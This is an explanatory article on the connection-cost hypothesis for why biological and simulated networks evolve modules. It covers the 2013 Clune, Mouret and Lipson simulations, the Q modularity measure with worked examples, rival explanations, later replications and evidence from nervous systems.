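# The connection-cost hypothesis for the evolutionary origin of modularity

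## What modularity is and why its evolution needs explaining

The connection-cost hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why the networks inside living things, such as brains and systems of interacting genes, divide into modules. According to the hypothesis, building and running connections takes resources, so natural selection favours networks that work with fewer or shorter ones, and modules arise as a by-product. Clune, Mouret and Lipson proposed it as an account of biological evolution in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013) and tested it in computer simulations, though the underlying idea goes back to the neuroanatomy of the 1890s.

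### Networks, modules and evolvability

A network consists of nodes and the connections between them. The nodes may be neurons, genes, proteins or the units of a computer model. A connection may be one neuron signaling to another, one gene raising or lowering the activity of another, or two proteins binding. A module is a group of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network. Modularity is the degree to which a network divides into such groups.

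In Darwin's finches, for example, separate sets of genes influence the width and the length of the beak, so a mutation in one set can widen the beak without changing its length. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) suggests that this separation may have helped the birds evolve their wide range of beak shapes.

The finch genes also show functional modularity, which means that each module handles a separate part of the task. If the same genes instead formed two dense clusters that each affected both width and length, the network would be modular in its wiring but not in its function.

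Sparsity is also distinct from modularity. A sparse network has few of its possible connections, however they are arranged. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of the possible interactions exist in the gene regulation of bacteria and yeast. Modular networks tend to be sparse because most of the possible connections between their modules are missing, but a sparse network can also spread its connections evenly and have no modules. This matters for the connection-cost hypothesis because a penalty on connections will make a network sparser more or less automatically, whereas the further claim that the surviving connections will form clusters needs evidence.

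Biologists care about modules largely because of evolvability, the capacity of a population to adapt quickly to a new environment. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) gives two reasons why modules should increase evolvability. A change inside one module need not disturb the others, and evolution can reuse existing modules in new combinations. In a less modular network, a mutation that improves one function is more likely to damage another.

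### Measuring modularity

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the standard score, Q, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Q is the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share that would fall there by chance. Without the subtraction, any network would score highest with all its nodes in a single module, because no connections would run between modules, but that division would give no information about the network.

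For a network whose connections have no direction, *Overlapping modularity at the critical point of k-clique percolation* (2013) gives the formula in a form that is easy to work by hand:

Q = Σ ( l / M − (d / 2M)² )

The sum runs over the modules. M is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside a given module, and d is the sum of the connection counts of that module's nodes. The squared term is the fraction of connections expected to fall inside the module by chance. Each connection has two ends, so the network has 2M ends, and d of them belong to the module. If the ends paired up at random, the probability that a given connection had both ends in the module would be about (d / 2M)².

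Two triangles joined by a single connection between a corner of each form a network with six nodes and seven connections, so M = 7. If each triangle is a module, it has three internal connections, so l = 3, and its nodes have 2, 2 and 3 connections, so d = 7. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and the two together give Q ≈ 0.36.

If three connections join the triangles instead of one, M and d both rise to 9, while l stays at 3 because nothing inside the triangles has changed. Each triangle then contributes 3/9 − (9/18)², about 0.083, and Q falls to about 0.17 because the triangles are less separate from each other.

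Each of these scores is for one particular division of the network. In the first example, if the corner that carries the bridge swaps groups with one of the far corners of the other triangle, Q drops to about −0.08. A network's Q is the score of the best division that anyone can find. The following table gives this score for five ways of wiring six nodes, which could have at most 15 connections.

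| Network of six nodes | Connections | Best Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 6 | 0.50 |
| Two triangles with one connection between them | 7 | 0.36 |
| Two triangles with three connections between them, one from each corner | 9 | 0.17 |
| A single ring | 6 | 0.17 |
| Every node connected to every other | 15 | 0 |

The ring is sparser than the two bridged triangles but scores less than half as much, so a sparse network is not necessarily modular. The two modules in the top row have no connections between them and still score only 0.5, because the maximum Q depends on the number of modules. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Network Modularity* explains that for equal-sized modules, the maximum is 1 minus 1 divided by their number. A Q of 0.36 is therefore high for a network with two modules.

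Q values of about 0.3 to 0.4 usually go with clear modules, according to *Quality functions in community detection* (2007). The paper also warns against comparing networks of very different size, because the maximum Q tends to rise with size. Random networks can have surprisingly high Q, because some parts are denser by chance and a search for the best division will find them. The effect is stronger in sparse networks. Espinosa-Soto generated random networks of ten nodes and found an average Q of 0.28 with 20 connections but only 0.14 with 50. So when a penalty removes connections, Q may rise somewhat just because the network is sparser. One remedy is to compare each network with random networks that have the same number of connections.

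Finding the best division is hard because the number of possible divisions grows rapidly with network size, from 203 for six nodes to about 52 trillion for twenty. In *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), Newman offered a shortcut. It starts from a table that lists, for every pair of nodes, the actual number of connections minus the number expected by chance. A standard calculation, finding the table's leading eigenvector, gives each node a positive or negative number, and the signs split the network into two groups. The procedure then tries to split each group again, and stops when no further split raises Q. Clune and colleagues used an efficient approximation of this kind, drawing also on a version for networks whose connections have a direction. In their networks, signals ran only from inputs to outputs.

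### Why the evolution of modules is a puzzle

Even if modules make a lineage more adaptable, that benefit does not easily explain why they evolved, because natural selection acts on differences in survival and reproduction that exist now. Modularity, as Espinosa-Soto points out, concerns how a mechanism is put together and only indirectly what it produces. Two finches with identical beaks do equally well today, whether the genes behind those beaks are organized into separate modules or entangled. When conditions change later, the descendants of the finch with separate modules can adapt faster.

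Clune and colleagues conclude that selection for evolvability is at best indirect and may be too weak to explain how much modularity there is in nature. They also note that selection for evolvability cannot act until a network is already modular enough to adapt faster, so something else may have to produce the first modules.

Simulated evolution strengthened the case that modularity needs explaining, because it usually produces non-modular designs when the task stays the same. In these simulations, a computer scores a population of candidate designs on a task, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats the cycle many times. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain that non-modular solutions to a task far outnumber modular ones and often perform slightly better. Even a population that begins with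 a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to add a connection between modules that one of them almost always brings a small immediate gain.

Kashtan and colleagues' mathematical model contains a case small enough to check by hand. A network has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to that output. The goal is to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into the outputs 1 and 1. A modular network does this with two connections of strength 1, one from each input to its own output. A tangled network, in which each input feeds both outputs, does it equally well with four connections of strength 0.5. The model reduces each network's fitness slightly, in proportion to the sum of its squared connection strengths. That sum is 2 for the modular network and 1 for the tangled one, so the tangled network is fitter.

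The tangled network does better in this example because the cost depends on the square of each connection's strength. One strong connection therefore costs more than two of half the strength, which favours networks with many weak connections. If every connection had the same cost regardless of strength, the modular network would do better, because it has two connections and the tangled one has four. The connection-cost hypothesis concerns costs that grow with the number or length of connections, so its plausibility for any given system depends on whether the real costs in that system take such a form.

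### The main answers

One answer is that the task changes over time. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon argued in 2005 that modules evolve under modularly varying goals, meaning an environment whose overall task keeps changing while its subtasks stay the same. In an example from Kashtan and colleagues, a circuit with four inputs must sometimes report whether the first two inputs differ *and* the last two differ, and at other times whether the first two differ *or* the last two do. Both tasks require the same two comparisons, and only the final step changes. A circuit with a separate module for each comparison can adapt by rewiring that step, so selection can favor its adaptability at every switch. It is less certain that such switches are common enough in nature. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner mention the gene network that helps to lay out the body segments of insects, a robust module that many species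 share. They think it unlikely that continuing modular changes in the demands on a fly's segments keep this network separate.

The connection-cost hypothesis does not require a changing environment. Wiring has a cost in every generation, so a network that does the same work with less of it has an immediate advantage. If the work divides into parts, the network must keep the connections within each part but can lose many of those between parts without doing the work less well, which leaves a set of modules. Any gain in evolvability plays no role in starting this process. The costs are easiest to see in a nervous system, where the body must grow and maintain each fibre and spend energy sending signals along it, and the signals take time to arrive. For genes and proteins, Clune and colleagues suggest less direct limits: the DNA near a gene has room for only so many regulatory proteins to attach,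 and a protein's surface has room for only so many others to bind. They leave it to future work to establish these limits.

The two answers are compatible. A connection cost could produce the first modules, which would solve the problem of how modularity begins, and selection for adaptability could then increase it. Modules might also arise through specialisation, as selection adds new patterns of gene activity for particular body parts while keeping the old ones; through gene duplication, which copies a gene along with its connections; or through a bias in mutation, if mutations weaken interactions more often than they strengthen them.

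### The connection-cost idea before 2013

Clune and colleagues credit the idea to the neuroscientists Santiago Ramón y Cajal (1899) and Georg Striedter (2005).

Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who established that the nervous system consists of separate cells, set out three laws of economy in his treatise on the texture of the nervous system. Delgado-García (2015) summarises them in *Cajal and the Conceptual Weakness of Neural Sciences*. Nerve pathways are as short as possible, which saves time; fibres leave the cell at the point best placed for their destination, which saves material; and cells and their branches fit together without gaps, which saves space. Ramón y Cajal saw that these savings could conflict, and that the nervous system sometimes uses more material to save time. But *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* notes that he neither measured these economies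 nor explained how they interact.

Delgado-García links economy to modules by describing the packing of neurons with similar functions into nuclei (compact clusters of nerve cells) as an expected result of the three laws. However, a module here is a cluster of connections, so a nucleus is a module only if its cells also connect mainly to one another. That is likely where long fibres take a lot of resources, but it does not follow from the packing alone.

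Work on brain size comes closer to the modern form of the argument. As a brain gains neurons, it becomes harder to keep each one connected to the same proportion of the others, and longer fibres make it difficult to keep signals on time. *Why is brain size so important* (2000) describes greater modularity as one way in which larger brains cope with these problems, because it shortens many of the connections. Striedter's *Précis of Principles of Brain Evolution* (2006) summarises a book whose central theme is brain size. The book's thesis is that evolutionary changes in absolute brain size tend to go along with changes in many other features, including the connections between neurons.

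The one related attempt at a test came in 1992, when Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan trained simulated neural networks with a preference for short connections, and the networks became more modular. In 2001 John Bullinaria questioned how general the finding was, after other learning methods failed to reproduce it. The 1992 networks also learned within a single lifetime, so it remained unknown until the 2013 simulations whether a cost on connections would produce modules over many generations of mutation and selection.

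## Simulated evolution with and without a connection cost

Connections have a cost in every living species, so biologists cannot remove that cost to see whether modules still evolve. Clune and colleagues gave this as one reason for testing the hypothesis in simulation, where they could switch the cost on and off. Selection favoured networks solely for giving correct answers in the performance-only treatment, and also for having lower connection costs in the performance-plus-cost treatment. The task stayed the same throughout.

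### The task and the networks

The main test was the retina task, which came from earlier work on changing goals. A network has eight inputs that represent the pixels of a small retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each half count as objects, and the lists for the two halves differ slightly. The network must determine whether both halves contain an object. It can do this by processing each half separately and then combining the results, but a network that mixes all eight pixels from the start can do just as well, because performance is measured only by the share of the 256 possible patterns that the network classifies correctly.

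The nodes form layers: eight inputs, then three hidden layers of up to eight, four and two nodes, then a single output. Each node connects only to nodes in the next layer, which allows at most 106 connections. Clune and colleagues calculate the output y of a node as

y = tanh( 20 × ( Σ w·x + b ) )

Here x is the output of a node that feeds into this one, w is the strength of that connection (−2, −1, 1 or 2) and b is a threshold between −2 and 2. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and the factor of 20 makes the change between these extremes so steep that the node works almost like a switch.

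Each trial began with random networks and ran for 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000. Each new network had a 20 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 20 per cent chance of losing one. Each node had a 1 in 24 chance of a small change in its threshold, and on average about two connections per network changed slightly in strength. Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials of each treatment and analysed the best network from each trial.

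### How the cost enters selection

To choose a parent, the program draws two networks at random and compares them. In the performance-only treatment, the more accurate network wins. In the performance-plus-cost treatment, the same rule applies to 75 per cent of comparisons. The other 25 per cent also include cost, and a network wins only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If neither network wins, the program picks the one that has fewer others close to it in performance and cost, which keeps the population varied.

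Under these rules, a network with a lower connection cost never wins outright against a more accurate one, so the cost matters mainly between networks that perform equally well. Counting cost in only 25 per cent of comparisons reflects an assumption that selection is stronger on performance than on wiring. The results were similar when cost counted in every comparison.

The default cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The inputs and the output have fixed positions. The program places the other nodes where they minimize this sum, because studies of animal nervous systems suggest that evolution has positioned neurons this way. The strength of a connection does not affect its cost, so a network cannot lower its cost by using many weak connections, as the tangled network could in the two-input example from Kashtan and colleagues.

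A toy calculation, which is not from the 2013 paper, shows why this cost favours a split between left and right. Eight inputs sit in a row at −3.5, −2.5, −1.5 and so on up to 3.5, and they feed two hidden nodes. If we count only horizontal distance, the sum of squared connection lengths is smallest when each node sits at the average position of its inputs. A node connected to the left half sits at −2, and its four connections have lengths of 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their squares add up to 5, and a second node connected to the right half brings the total to 10. If each node is connected to all eight inputs instead, both sit at 0 and the total is 84, or 42 for each node.

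| What the two hidden nodes read | Input connections | Total horizontal squared length |
|---|---|---|
| One reads the left half, the other the right half | 8 | 10 |
| Each reads every second input | 8 | 40 |
| Both read all eight inputs | 16 | 84 |

The split halves the number of connections and removes the longest ones, so the cost falls by almost nine-tenths. The calculation leaves out the rest of the network. It shows which arrangement a cost on squared length would favour if both could solve the task, but not whether two such nodes could solve it.

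### What evolved

The two treatments produced clearly different networks.

| Measure | Performance-plus-cost | Performance-only |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 56% | 0% |
| Trials with one node that solves the left half and another that solves the right | 39% | 0% |
| Median performance | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 3 | 65 |
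| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 12 | 222.5 |

The difference in Q would be weak evidence by itself, because the cost also makes networks sparser, and sparsity alone tends to raise Q. The second and third rows are more informative. For the second, Clune and colleagues split each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q, then checked whether the left inputs were in one group and the right inputs in the other. Sparsity alone would not be expected to separate the inputs in the way that matters for the task. This separation did not appear in 44 per cent of the trials with a cost, so the cost made functional modules common but did not guarantee them.

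The 2013 program does not seem to be the only one in which selection for performance alone fails to produce modules. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) also reports 50 trials on the retina task, and its typical networks did not group the inputs into modules when selected for performance alone. When the program rewarded a high Q directly, the networks frequently divided into left and right.

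The connection cost improved performance even though it was an extra demand. A score of 0.98 means about five wrong answers in 256, so the performance-only networks were nearly right, but most of them never removed the last errors. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer nodes and connections have fewer settings to get right, and that mutations do less damage in a modular network. They claim that evolution finds a good modular design more easily, though the best non-modular design might still equal or beat the best modular one.

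For the last two rows of the table, they took 50 perfect networks from each treatment and changed the task to reporting whether there was an object on *either* side. They then repeated the experiment in the opposite direction. As in the circuit example from Kashtan and colleagues, only the final step changed, which explains how networks with a separate solution for each half could adapt in as few as three generations.

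### The map of cost and modularity

To find out why the cost had these effects, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They could not check all of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible networks, and a random sample of more than two billion contained none that performed well. They therefore wrote a search program that rewarded networks for performing well and for differing in cost or modularity from those it had already found. They then mapped the best performance found at each point, with cost on one axis and modularity on the other.

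Perfect networks appeared throughout the map, including many with high connection costs and low modularity. This helps explain the performance-only result, because a population that reaches the high-cost, low-modularity region gains no immediate advantage by leaving it. Among perfect networks with a cost below about 125, however, modularity increased as cost fell, and the lowest-cost networks were highly modular. Many trials with a connection cost ended in this low-cost, modular region, but no performance-only trial did. The program may have missed good networks in some parts of the map, but the pattern fits the hypothesis closely because the populations became modular as they moved towards lower cost, even though selection never rewarded modularity itself.

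Clune and colleagues also found that, among random networks that did not solve any task, those with lower connection costs tended to be more modular. The link therefore comes partly from the geometry of networks in general, regardless of the task.

### The controls

Clune and colleagues tested whether the modularity depended on the layout of the retina, since the left inputs sit next to one another and a penalty on length might group them because they are neighbours. First, they replaced length with the number of connections, which makes position irrelevant. Both modularity and performance were still significantly higher than without a cost. Second, they kept the length cost but shuffled the positions of the inputs at the start of each trial. Median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the result with the original layout, and median performance was again 1.0. The toy calculation suggests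 why shuffling had so little effect. Even if left and right inputs alternate along the row, two nodes that each connect to only one set have a total cost of 40, less than half the cost of two nodes that connect to every input.

The benefit might also have come from the selection method, because any second objective can keep a population more varied. In a control experiment, each network was assigned a random number, and selection favored high numbers instead of low connection cost. Performance and modularity were significantly lower than with a connection cost.

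If a connection cost works only by removing connections, then mutations that delete connections more often than they add them might have the same effect. As another control, Clune and colleagues made deletions up to ten times as likely as additions, but the networks neither lost connections overall nor became modular. Selection on performance alone apparently kept the connections in place, so the cost had to act through selection to remove them.

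The results on a task without natural parts are harder to interpret. The network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost still raised Q well above its level under selection for performance alone, although Q was lower than on the ordinary retina task. A connection cost can therefore produce clusters even when the task has no natural parts. Part of the rise in Q on the ordinary retina task may thus have had nothing to do with the separation of left from right, and a high Q alone is not evidence of functional modularity.

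Finally, they tried two problems built from the "exclusive or" operation (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One problem placed five separate XOR problems side by side, and the other combined XOR problems in a hierarchy. Nearly every trial with a connection cost produced separate modules for the separate parts, compared with almost none without it, so the effect was not limited to the retina task. However, the XOR problems were even easier to divide than the retina task because no step had to join all the parts. Clune and colleagues also mention that another research group, after reading an early version of the paper, found that a connection cost produced modules in computer chip designs.

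### Limits of the 2013 experiment

The retina networks had at most 23 nodes, and signals passed through them in one direction. Brains and gene networks are far larger and contain many loops. Apart from the four-pixel task, every problem had parts that a network could solve separately, which is where reducing wiring and dividing the work sensibly most obviously coincide. The simulations also assumed a connection cost, so they show what follows if selection acts on wiring in this way, but not how strongly it does so in any organism.

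The adaptation test has two further weaknesses. It used only perfect networks so that both groups would start with equal performance, but these were much rarer without a cost. Collecting 50 of them on the "and" task took 110 trials with a cost and 320 without, so the test compared fairly ordinary networks from one treatment with an unusual minority from the other. The cost also remained in force after the task changed, so the two groups differed both in their structure at the switch and in the selection that followed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A fairer test of structure would have put both groups under the same selection after the switch.

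Clune and colleagues draw a more careful general conclusion in their paper than the press material does. They write that modularity probably has several causes, whose importance varies with the context, and that research should work out how much each contributes. According to the press material, modularity evolves because it saves on wiring and "not because it speeds up adaptation". It also quotes Clune as saying, "Without a cost, modules never form." This fairly describes the retina trials if it refers to the separation of left from right, but it is false as a general statement, because earlier simulations with changing goals had produced modules without a connection cost.

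### Later tests of the method

Clune and Mouret were involved in most of the later work on the method. One question was whether the cost would still work if the genome did not list every connection separately. In a method called HyperNEAT, the genome is a small program that calculates the strength of each connection from the positions of the two nodes. Such a genome easily produces repeated and symmetrical patterns, much as the same genes build both hands. *Evolving neural networks that are both modular and regular* (2014) added a connection cost to HyperNEAT. The resulting networks were significantly more modular, regular and accurate than those from HyperNEAT alone, and they also did better than those from a version of HyperNEAT designed to encourage modularity.

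The tasks in that work had repeated or symmetrical parts, which suit a genome that reuses its instructions. In *Does Aligning Phenotypic and Genotypic Modularity Improve the Evolution of Neural Networks?*, Huizinga, Mouret and Clune (2016) used two tasks whose parts differed. One was a version of the retina task in which half of the left objects differed from the right ones, and the other was a simulated six-legged robot that had to learn six movements, such as turning, jumping and crouching. They encouraged modules in the network, in the genome or in both, either with a connection cost or by selecting for Q directly. In general, performance improved only when they encouraged modules in both. If a single change to the genome alters several modules at once, evolution may be unable to improve each module separately, so a cost on the network's wiring may not be enough.

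*Investigating the evolution of modularity in neural networks*, a 2020 master's thesis from Stellenbosch University, tested the hypothesis outside the original group. It also used HyperNEAT and found that connection costs promoted modularity across a variety of tasks. A constraint based on competition between inputs worked about as well, so a connection cost may be only one of several wiring restrictions that can produce modules.

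Populations evolving under a connection cost became modular faster when they began with sparse networks than when they began with dense ones, in simulations by Bernatskiy and Bongard described in *Modularity and sparsity* (Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues, 2016). The paper's own experiment selected ten real swimming robots for gathering light, with no connection cost. Average fitness doubled over ten generations, but modularity did not follow the same trend. This agrees with the result for selection on performance alone, though ten generations is a very short run and a programming fault made the signals to the robots' tails oscillate.

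In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) applied the method to networks that learn during their lifetimes. Artificial networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, because learning changes the connections the old skill depended on. In the simulation, an organism had to learn which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous. The foods changed between summer and winter, and each season occurred three times in a lifetime, so an organism that remembered the previous summer had an advantage. Some neurons could increase or decrease learning in other parts of the network. Ellefsen and colleagues ran 100 trials of each treatment for 20,000 generations and used the number of connections as the cost.

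Median performance was 0.94 with the cost and 0.78 without it. The inputs that signalled reward and punishment were in a separate module from the food inputs in 31 per cent of the trials with a cost and 4 per cent of those without. The remaining networks from the cost treatment were only slightly more modular than the performance-only networks, with a median Q of 0.25 against 0.20. To test whether better memory explained the advantage, Ellefsen and colleagues erased everything that the organisms had learned at the end of each season. Both treatments then reached 0.91, so the benefit of the cost came from better retention. It is less clear whether modules were responsible. The networks with a cost had a median of 35.5 connections, compared with 82 for those without, and Ellefsen and colleagues accept that sparsity itself may have reduced the forgetting.

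Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, came closer to separating modularity from the other effects of a connection cost. They studied hierarchy, in which small modules combine into larger ones. The main task had three levels, so a network could first combine neighbouring pairs of its eight inputs, then combine those results in pairs, and then join the last two. They ran 30 trials per treatment, again with 1,000 networks and 25,000 generations. In the treatment with a cost, it counted every time networks were compared for selection. The networks with a cost became more modular and more hierarchical, solved more of the intermediate steps and found a solution sooner. Final performance was similar in the two treatments. In both, evolution did not reliably produce working networks without an extra reward for behaving differently from the rest of the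 population.

Mengistu and colleagues added a treatment that kept the connection cost but also selected against modularity. Its networks were no more modular than the performance-only networks, yet they were more hierarchical and adapted significantly faster to a new task. A connection cost can therefore make networks more adaptable without making them more modular, which weakens the case that modules alone explained the rapid adaptation reported in 2013. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the benefit to hierarchy, but the cost also favored networks with fewer connections, and they acknowledge that this sparsity might explain some or all of the gain in adaptability.

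## Rival explanations tested in simulations and in organisms

A changing environment is the main rival to connection costs as an explanation for modularity. The retina task comes from Kashtan and Alon's 2005 experiments with modularly varying goals, so researchers can compare the two explanations on nearly the same problem.

### Goals that keep changing

Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks, and neither became modular when the goal was fixed. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), an AI alignment researcher's summary of a chapter in Alon's textbook, reports that the circuits did become modular when their goal changed every 20 generations but each new goal combined much the same subtasks. The circuits' parts matched the subtasks, and the circuits reached a given level of performance much faster than those with a fixed goal.

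Kashtan and Alon evolved neural networks to solve the retina task, alternating the goal between finding objects on both sides and finding one on either side. The networks evolved one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the two outputs. Kashtan and Alon measured modularity with a version of Q that adjusts for the average score of random networks, so sparsity alone should not account for the result.

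Espinosa-Soto points out that, in the same work, switching between unrelated goals did not promote modularity, and modularity dropped abruptly once the goals stopped changing. The explanation therefore holds only if the environment keeps changing in a way that preserves the subtasks.

Switching between goals can favour modules because a modular network needs fewer mutations to adapt. With the node formula from the 2013 experiments, a single mutation can be enough. Suppose that one node outputs 1 when there is an object on the left and −1 when there is none, a second node does the same for the right, and the output node adds both values, with connection strengths of 1, to its own threshold. If that threshold is −1, the total is positive only when both halves contain an object, so the network computes "and". If a mutation changes the threshold to 0, the total is −2 when neither half contains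 an object and at least 0 otherwise. The 2013 program counts 0 as a yes, so the network now computes "or".

In a tangled network, no node holds the answer for either half, and the same switch will usually require changes to many connections. The lineages that recover first after each switch leave more descendants, so modules spread as long as the switches continue. However, this argument compares a modular network with a typical tangled one, and some tangled networks may need just as few changes to meet the other goal.

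### A failed replication

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers to the field carry out research projects, tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's 2005 neural-network experiment. The team's networks stayed non-modular whether the goal was fixed or switching, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. The team had left out the logic circuits and used simpler rules for choosing parents than the 2005 study did, but reasoned that an effect as general as the one originally described should survive such changes.

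The team suggested that repeated switching between two known goals favors networks that are good at that particular switch. A non-modular network that happens to need very few changes to switch could then outperform a modular one, whose advantage is in adapting to unfamiliar goals. To test this, the team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same subtasks, without repeating any. It also acknowledged that its program might be unable to find modular solutions under any conditions.

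The team planned to repeat the 2005 experiment more closely and to repeat the 2013 experiment. In June 2022 it still described the neural-network result as unreplicated and had reported no results from a repeat of the 2013 experiment. It was inviting others to try the logic-circuit experiment, and Kashtan was willing to supply the original code for it.

The 2013 study by Clune and colleagues makes it less likely that the original effect was an illusion. In their own simulations with changing goals, networks became modular when the goals changed quickly enough. Networks therefore do not inevitably become tuned to a familiar switch, and some detail of the 2022 program may explain its failure to reproduce the effect. The question remains open without a closer replication, but an effect that disappears after modest changes to the method is a weaker candidate for a general cause of modularity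 in nature.

### Changing goals and connection costs together

Clune and colleagues compared the two pressures directly and found that a connection cost in a fixed environment produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective. When the goals changed too slowly to have much effect, the connection cost produced significantly more modularity than the changing goals did. Networks that evolved under both pressures were the most modular, significantly more so than those that evolved under the cost alone.

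Both mechanisms can therefore contribute to modularity. Clune and colleagues suggest that they may act in sequence, with a connection cost producing the first modules and selection for adaptability then adding to them. If so, the modules are more than a "spandrel", evolutionary biology's term for a by-product of selection for something else.

The simulations support the idea that the pressures reinforce each other, but they do not test this sequence, because both pressures acted at the same time. A more direct test would be to evolve networks with a connection cost, remove the cost, and then begin switching the goals. If modularity persisted or rose in these networks, while networks with no history of connection costs stayed non-modular, the proposal would have much stronger support.

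### Specialisation and sparsity

An organism can also face several tasks at once in a constant environment. An animal's cells share the same genes, but this gene network must settle into different patterns of activity in different tissues. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner tested whether such specialisation could produce modules.

In one study, researchers evolved 200 populations of simulated gene networks, each with ten genes. Each gene was on or off depending on the combined influence of its active regulators. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one target pattern. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that still produced this pattern from some starting conditions but produced a second pattern from others. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five differed.

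Modularity rose in most populations. An example network from the earlier stage has a Q value of 0.18, and one from the later stage has a Q value of 0.39. In the later network, the five constant genes and the five changing genes form separate modules. Selection probably removes connections between the two sets because a gene that must stay on in both tissues will have trouble doing so if it is regulated mainly by genes that switch off in one of them. In support of this, modularity did not rise when all ten genes differed between the patterns, although the networks still evolved to produce both. Adding a third pattern raised modularity again.

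Modules that evolved through specialisation lasted for at least 10,000 more generations without any change in what selection favoured, unlike those that evolved under changing goals. Specialisation is therefore a better explanation than changing goals for long-lasting modules such as the insect segment network.

Espinosa-Soto later asked whether sparsity could explain the modularity of gene networks without specialisation. The first test used 12 real networks that control development in plants and animals. For each one, Espinosa-Soto generated 1,000 random networks with the same number of connections at every gene, and calculated how many standard deviations the real network's Q lay above the average for the random networks. The table shows five of the 12.

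| Gene network | Genes | Connections | Q | Average random Q | Standard deviations above random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early tissues of the sea urchin | 79 | 209 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 11.3 |
| Activation of macrophages (immune cells) | 94 | 170 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 6.4 |
| Flower organs of thale cress | 15 | 43 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Mesoderm of the fruit fly | 48 | 78 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Maturation of B cells (immune cells) | 22 | 39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.4 |

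The fly network has a much higher Q than the flower network but stands out less from its random counterparts, so the raw score can be misleading. All 12 networks scored above the random average, which would happen about once in 4,000 samples if real networks were equally likely to fall above or below it. But six of the 12 were less than two standard deviations above it, so the evidence for those six is weak individually, even though it is strong for the group as a whole.

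The second test was a simulation like the earlier one, except that Espinosa-Soto varied how readily mutations added connections. In networks with about 30 of the 100 possible connections, selection for a second pattern raised modularity from roughly the average for random networks to 2.6 standard deviations above it, compared with only 1.3 in networks with about 70 connections. When selection favoured a single pattern, a change in mutation that was expected to halve the number of connections did not make the networks more modular than random ones. Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for modules in gene networks, but that it strengthens the effect of specialisation.

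These results are a problem for the idea that sparse networks become modular automatically. They are less of a problem for the connection-cost hypothesis, because the simulation made networks sparse by changing the mutations and did not select against costly connections. The single-pattern task also had no separate parts for modules to match. However, the results cast some doubt on the 2013 finding that a connection cost raised Q even on the four-pixel task, because that comparison used raw Q and the rise may reflect little more than sparsity.

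### Mutation and network size

In most simulated evolution, including the 2013 experiments, a mutation adds to or subtracts from the strength of a connection. Friedlander and colleagues argue that real mutations are closer to multiplication. A mutation that removes a chemical bond between two molecules changes their binding energy by a roughly fixed amount. Because binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, the mutation multiplies the strength by some factor.

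Multiplicative mutations keep small numbers small, because a number close to zero changes very little with each mutation. In the simplest example, two numbers must evolve to add up to 1. With additive mutations, populations spread out over all the possible answers, such as 0.3 and 0.7, whereas with multiplicative mutations they gather near 1 and 0. In a network, a connection with a strength near zero is effectively absent.

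Friedlander and colleagues then evolved networks in which signals passed through a middle layer and the goal was for each output to depend on only one input. A network can do this with separate pathways, or with overlapping connections whose unwanted effects cancel out. Both mutation rules led to accurate networks, but only multiplicative mutations reliably led to separate pathways, even though the goal never changed and connections had no cost. The effect required a goal with separable parts. It also required selection that was not too strict, because very strict selection stopped the population from exploring enough alternatives.

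The performance-only networks in the 2013 comparison evolved with additive mutations, so they may have lacked modules partly because of the mutation rule, not only because connections had no cost. Repeating both treatments with multiplicative mutations would show how much a connection cost adds to modularity. Friedlander and colleagues expect that the cost would still increase sparsity and modularity.

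Modules may also simply work better in large networks. Tosh, in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), starts from an earlier finding that a fixed modular design outperformed non-modular ones in networks of 145 nodes, but not in networks of 25. When Tosh let the connections evolve gradually, the populations got stuck on non-modular designs and never reached the better modular ones. Copying a small working network whole seemed more promising, so modular designs might evolve through gene duplication instead.

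### Evidence from living things

The simulations show that several mechanisms can produce modules. To find out which did so in organisms, biologists have to rely mostly on comparisons and correlations.

Evidence for selection on wiring is strongest in nervous systems. Clune and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that evolution has reduced the total length of the wiring, either by limiting long connections or by placing neurons close to the ones they connect with. They also cite the vascular system, where the connections are blood vessels. This evidence supports the assumption that long connections have a cost. However, evolution could shorten the wiring of a tangled network by rearranging its neurons without changing which ones connect, which would leave the network just as tangled. To support the full hypothesis, biologists would need to show that the cost also influenced which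 neurons connect, and that this is why the network has modules.

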